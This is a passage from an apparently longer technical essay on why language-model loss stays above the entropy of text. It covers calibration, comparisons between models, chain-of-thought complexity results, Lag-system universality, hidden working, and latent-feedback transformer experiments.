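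*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistics of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more training data. One is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls with longer context. The predictions agreed well with small transformers trained on simple stories and Wikipedia articles. But theories that explain the exponents, and so how fast the loss approaches its limit, do not explain what the constant at that limit consists of.

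### Why good calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Across all the cases where it gives a token a 70% probability, that token should come next 70% of the time. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the context, so good calibration doesn't show that a model has found the true distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always outputs the overall frequency of each token. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, this predictor gives it a 5% probability everywhere, and "the" does come next 5% of the time.

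For a fully calibrated model, they show that the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(q)=H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q_X)$$

Y is the next token, X is the context, and q_X is the distribution the model outputs after X. The first term is the true entropy. The second is the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's output does not capture.

In the factoring example, suppose that all 22 candidates are equally common. A predictor that stops after looking at the last digit is calibrated, because each candidate is correct in one case out of 22. A predictor that does four divisions is also calibrated, and so is one that factors the number completely. Their losses on the prompt about 8,633 are 4.5, 4.2 and 0 bits. A calibrated predictor divides its probability correctly among the candidates it has left, but another predictor might have eliminated more of them.

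Trained models seem to be close to calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public checkpoints to better match observed frequencies, the models' loss fell by less than 0.34%. Such tests can only check summaries of a model's output, because a complete distribution over 100,000 tokens hardly ever occurs twice. A simple adjustment could still miss, for example, that a model is too confident about sums and too cautious about names.

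Comparing models can reveal some of the error that calibration leaves hidden. Suppose one network has ruled out 3, 7, 11 and 13 as factors of 8,633, and another has ruled out 17, 19, 23 and 29. Each has 18 candidates left and a loss of 4.2 bits. Multiplying their probabilities together and rescaling rules out all eight primes, which leaves 14 candidates and a loss of 3.8 bits. The comparison reveals about 0.4 bits of avoidable loss. The other 3.8 bits are also avoidable, but the comparison cannot reveal them because both networks share that error. If both had tried the same four primes, their predictions would have been identical and the comparison would have revealed nothing.

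In real models, the error that networks share shrinks faster with size than the error that shows up as disagreement between them. Among Qwen's dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size removes about 47% of the shared error and 24% of the disagreement. But shared error here means the loss that remains above the constant assumed for the text's entropy. If that constant includes loss from calculations that none of these networks can complete, that part of their shared error is wrongly counted as entropy.

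## What changes when the model may compute for longer

A network that cannot factor 8,633 in one forward pass may still find the factors if it can write out steps before it answers. It can try one prime per line, such as "8,633 ÷ 17 leaves 14" and "8,633 ÷ 19 leaves 7", and reach 89 on the 24th line. Each pass then has to do only a small part of the work, because it can read the earlier results in the text already written.

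### How written steps add depth

A transformer caches the vectors of earlier positions, but Wang, Cai and colleagues point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) that a result from layer 20 is available only to layers above 20 at later positions. A written token enters the next pass at the bottom, so every layer can use it. A model that writes n tokens therefore runs n passes in a chain, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat as one large circuit made of copies of the network. Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 4,490 steps per pass, so 1,000 written tokens allow up to about 4.5 million steps. If each of its 26 layers does one useful round per pass, the total is 26,000 rounds instead of 26.

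Writing also helps when a network stores invented facts in the wrong layers. Once the model has written the name of the town, the next pass starts from that name at the bottom layer and can reach facts about the town in whichever layer they are stored.

But a token carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits, while the top vector in Wang and colleagues' network has 1,536 numbers. The thousand applications of SHA-256 need 64,000 rounds in a row, and the intermediate state after each round has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. A 26-layer network that does one round per layer has to write this state about three times per application, or 192,000 digits in all.

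### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of steps

Theorists study how many written steps a transformer needs as its input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives results for three rates of growth in the number of steps, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds the case with no limit on steps.

| Written steps for n input tokens | Example for a million tokens | What transformers can solve |
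|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | 20 | only problems in LOGSPACE |
| about n | 1 million | all regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones |
| up to any fixed power of n | 10¹² for n² | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | no limit | everything a computer can solve |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because the model writes so little text. A computer with memory proportional to log n can store all of that text and recompute each of the model's passes when needed, so the model can solve only problems that this computer can solve. Unless certain complexity classes are equal, the model cannot decide whether one point can be reached from another along one-way streets, or solve P-complete problems.

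With a number of steps proportional to the input length, the model can write a note for every input token. This lets it recognize every regular language, meaning it can solve any problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve in one pass over the text. For example, it can track the shuffled cups by writing down their arrangement after each shuffle. At most, it can recognize the context-sensitive languages, which are those that a nondeterministic machine (one that may guess) can recognize with memory proportional to the input length.

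For polynomial numbers of steps, the result holds for transformers with two small changes to attention and rescaling. One direction is simple, because a computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. For the other direction, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved, and its new internal state. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the head's current position, then attends to the last step at which the head was there. A few layers can do this, however long the computation has run. According to the survey, any function that takes linear time needs only a linear number of written steps.

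*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that allowing transformers even slightly more written steps lets them solve problems they could not solve before. This resembles the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns about running time, with written steps in place of machine steps.

A model can also gain depth without writing anything, by running the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that these looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when the number of iterations is logarithmic. Each loop updates the vectors at all positions, whereas each chain-of-thought step adds one token.

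All these theorems are about the best possible parameters. They don't show that training finds parameters that use the steps well.

### Simulating any computer

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can simulate any computer by reading and extending a text, using its trained parameters unchanged rather than ideal ones.

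Ordinary text generation cannot do this, however long it runs. A model reads at most a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. If it always picks the same next token for the same input, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself.

Schuurmans and colleagues therefore changed which part of the text the model reads. The window starts at the beginning of the text and moves forward one symbol after each step, while the model adds its output to the end. The text ahead of the window works as a queue that can grow without limit. If the model copies each symbol it reads, a queue containing ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, so the model eventually rereads everything in memory.

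This procedure amounts to a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 in which each rule matches a few symbols at the front of a string and appends others at the end. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine by Neary and Woods into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on only two symbols. They then wrote a prompt that led Gemini to apply all 2,027 rules correctly. Those checks cover every possible step of any computation on this system.

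The proof has three conditions:

- The text may grow without limit, and something outside the model moves the window along it.
- The model always picks the most likely token, with all other sources of randomness fixed.
- The model may output two symbols before the window moves. With only one, the text could never grow, and the model could simulate only machines whose memory is limited to the length of the input.

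The result doesn't establish how fast the model computes. To reach a symbol in the middle of the queue, the model has to copy everything in front of it. The prompt also supplies all the rules, so the model only has to act as a lookup table with 2,027 rows, and the depth of the computation comes from repeating the lookup. A model that can simulate any computer in this way may still fail to find a method for solving a problem by itself.

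### Answering a question and scoring a text

When a model answers a question, it can write any intermediate steps, and only the answer is judged. Published text usually omits these steps. For example, a textbook prints "8,633 = 89 × 97" without the failed divisions. A model predicting this line reads the tokens on the page rather than tokens it chose, so it cannot use them to pass results from one forward pass to the next. If it needs more than one pass to predict a token, it has to insert hidden intermediate steps of its own.

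The probability of the next visible text x after the context c is then a sum over every possible working z:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,z)$$

Suppose the model does the hidden divisions correctly 60% of the time and then gives 89 a probability of 99%. The other 40% of the time it makes a slip and gives 89 only 5%. The exact probability of 89 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.614, a loss of 0.70 bits. If the model wrote only one working and based its prediction on that, its average loss would be 1.74 bits, because the loss is so large when it makes a slip.

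With workings of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. Averaging over a sample of workings estimates the sum, but poorly if a few rare workings contribute most of the probability. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden vectors instead of hidden words. For each text, the method runs a short optimization to find which hidden vectors probably generated it. This replaces the exact sum with an approximation.

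### What hidden working adds in principle

Lin and colleagues also studied autoregressive models with hidden symbols. The model writes a string, and a fast procedure deletes some of the symbols to leave the visible text. The whole string may be at most polynomially longer than the visible text.

Their Theorem 5 states that the texts such a model can produce may form an NP-complete set. An example is the procedure described earlier, which chooses values and then writes a formula they satisfy. If the values are hidden, the model can produce exactly the formulas that have a solution. Each step of the writing is still easy, but the probability of a given formula is now a sum over all its solutions. Even deciding whether that probability is above zero means solving satisfiability.

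That proof depends on special features of logical formulas. Theorem 6 is more general and allows compact parameters that depend on the text's length. The possible texts can then form any nonempty set in NP/poly, but no other set. NP/poly contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check with the help of compact advice. Such a model could guess a text and a proof that the text belongs to the set, without printing either, and then check the proof. If the proof is correct, the model prints the text. Otherwise, it prints a valid text of the same length stored in its parameters.

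The hidden part has to come before the visible text it helps to produce. If it came afterwards, the model would already have given the visible text a probability, and an ordinary autoregressive model that stopped after the visible text could give it the same one.

Hidden working makes texts easy to write but hard to score. Lin and colleagues compare it with the other designs:

| Design | Compact parameters | Fast scoring | Fast writing |
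|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based model | yes | yes, up to a constant factor | no |
| Autoregressive model with hidden symbols | yes | no | yes |
| Table of all texts | no | yes | yes |

The first design has all three advantages but cannot represent every distribution that the others can. Some models restrict their hidden symbols to keep the sum easy to compute, but they then lose the ability to represent those additional distributions. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which such models also predicted text less well than models without the restriction.

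In Theorem 5, the model produces solvable formulas by choosing the solution first, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to solve a given formula. When the formula is already in the text, the model can only start its working after it, and a polynomial amount of working solves only problems in P.

### Extra computation on ordinary text

To test how much a longer computation helps with everyday text, researchers have built networks that pass vectors as well as tokens from one position to the next. In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, the top vector at each position joins the next token at the bottom of the network. When a 24-layer transformer reads a fixed page of 1,000 tokens without this feedback, the path from bottom to top is 24 layers long. With feedback, a path can go up through all the layers at one position, down to the bottom of the next, and up again, passing through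 24,000 layers in total. Sheffield and colleagues say this design could greatly increase the computation a model does without writing it down. When a model writes its own text, the path through its tokens is already that long, so feedback lets more information pass between positions but doesn't lengthen the path.

Training on the exact chain would mean processing the tokens one after another. Wang and colleagues instead passed the whole text through the network up to three times, and each pass after the first used the vectors that the previous pass had produced one position earlier. In the 400-billion-token training run that used less computation, three quarters of training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. The extra passes raised the training computation by 28%. Generating a token takes less than 1% more computation than usual.

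The 1-billion-parameter models that ran over the given text two or three times matched the validation loss of standard models trained on twice as many tokens. Feedback also helped when the models wrote out their steps. After instruction tuning, the model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with feedback and 67.9% without it.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact losses for this design and for the one it proposes, in which every layer can read the outputs of the same and higher layers at the previous position. The table shows these losses in nats per token on text outside the training set.

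| Total parameters | Standard | Full-bandwidth | Attention latent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 2.058 | 2.045 | 2.033 |
| 2.6 billion | 1.940 | 1.926 | 1.917 |
| 4.0 billion | 1.846 | 1.832 | 1.824 |

The better design lowers the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats, or about 1.2%. The models in each row have nearly equal parameters and training data, but they use different amounts of computation. Feedback adds 25% to the computation needed for training, and the feedback models ran over each test text three times, while the standard model ran once. When the model generates text token by token, attention latent feedback adds only 1.1% to the computation.

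At 1.6 billion parameters, a standard model would need 1.38 times as many training tokens to match attention latent feedback, and 1.18 times as many to match the full-bandwidth design. The 1.18 figure is much lower than the factor of two in Wang and colleagues' tests, which differed in network type, data and training schedule.

The advantage of feedback mostly disappears if the standard model can be made larger. Going from the 1.6-billion-parameter to the 2.6-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 times as much training computation and lowers the loss by 0.118 nats. At that rate, 25% more computation would lower the loss by about 0.026 nats, slightly more than feedback does. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that a larger standard model uses the extra training computation about as well. Feedback is more attractive when data is scarce or model size is fixed.

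*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) avoids the repeated runs by computing the fed-back states in advance with another network. The resulting models, with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, did better than standard transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and as well or better with equal computation. The benefit was larger on an artificial task that requires tracking a changing state. A tiny model with feedback beat transformers of the same size trained on eight times as much data.

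Other designs use the extra computation at the current token. PonderLM-2 inserts a hidden step before each token and feeds the network's own output into that step, which doubles the length of the sequence. Looped models, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, run some of their layers several times per token. However, Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which a few loops with a complete training signal could beat more loops with a shortened one at equal training computation.

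In *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the network processes several versions of each token, each with its own starting vector, and predicts from the last. With four versions per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would take 4,000 positions. WeChat AI reports that this method raised the average benchmark score by 0.99 points for a model with 80 billion parameters and by 1.03 points for one with 617 billion. None of the versions starts from the network's output, so they add parallel work but no serial depth, as filler tokens do. A gain from extra computation therefore doesn't always mean that the network lacked sequential steps.

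### How much of the loss is missing computation?

These experiments suggest that a little extra computation removes about 1% of the loss on everyday text. The gain depends on using the feedback during prediction. When Xiong and colleagues switched it off, their models were no better than standard ones.

Xiong and colleagues ran their 1.6-billion-parameter model over the test text 32 times, enough for results to pass along a chain of 31 tokens. Most of the gain came with the second run, and the loss settled within a few more. Training with three runs instead of two lowered the loss by only another 0.001 nats. Ordinary text may rarely need long chains of steps, but a network trained with only two or three runs has also had little chance to learn a method that takes thirty. The experiment therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the missing computation.

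The gains on different tasks suggest which tokens benefit. For the 4-billion model, I convert Xiong and colleagues' scores for the correct answers into bits per answer token. Feedback lowers the loss by about 0.13 bits on mathematics problems, 0.05 on reading comprehension, and 0.04 on both general knowledge and common sense. This order is expected if extra computation helps most where the answer follows from the text and least where the network must recall it. However, the mathematics figure comes from only two sets of problems.

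The evidence is limited because the models with published losses are small, the tests used few runs, and the results by task do not show which tokens in ordinary prose gain most from longer computation. Part of the improvement may also come from better access to earlier results rather than from a longer chain of steps.

### What more time does not provide

For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the problem's size that longer computation soon stops being enough. Each true-or-false variable added to a formula doubles the number of combinations, so a model that tries them all must write twice as much. This kind of search is also far too slow to recover two 300-digit primes from their product. A model that tested a billion primes per second for a century would try about 3 × 10¹⁸ of the roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length.

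More time also doesn't supply a fact that the network never stored. Writing out intermediate steps can help the network combine facts or retrieve one that it recalls only in certain contexts, but computing for longer can't produce the founding year of a small museum if that year was absent from training. And if the next symbol in a text records a fair coin flip, even the ideal predictor loses one bit on it.

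Longer written computations are also more likely to contain an error. If a model wrote the 192,000 digits of the repeated hash with an average of one random error per 100,000 digits and never corrected itself, it would reach the right result only about 15% of the time.

### Retrieval and programs

Retrieval adds storage. The model writes a query, another system searches a collection of texts, and the results become part of the context. This can supply the museum's founding year, or circumstances that the original text left out, if someone wrote them down and the search finds them.

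A model that can run programs gains fast, nearly error-free computation by writing a few lines of code and copying the output. An ordinary computer can calculate the SHA-256 checksum of a 64-kilobyte script in under a millisecond, although the calculation takes as many rounds as the thousand hashes. Lin and colleagues note that a model could call such a procedure before predicting each symbol, and that this is another way to avoid the limits in their theorems if the procedure may take more than polynomial time.

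| What the model has to predict | Longer working | Retrieval | Running a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last of 360 mortgage balances | yes | only if someone published it | yes |
| The checksum of a script printed on the same page | in principle, with very long working | only if someone published it | yes |
| The founding year of a museum, never stored | no | yes, if a text states it | no |
| The factors of a new 600-digit product of two primes | no known practical method | no | no known practical method |
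| The next flip of a fair coin | no | no | no |

A program still needs sequential steps. As far as anyone knows, a computer without the secret primes has to do all the squarings in a time-lock puzzle one after another, but each squaring takes far less work than a forward pass.
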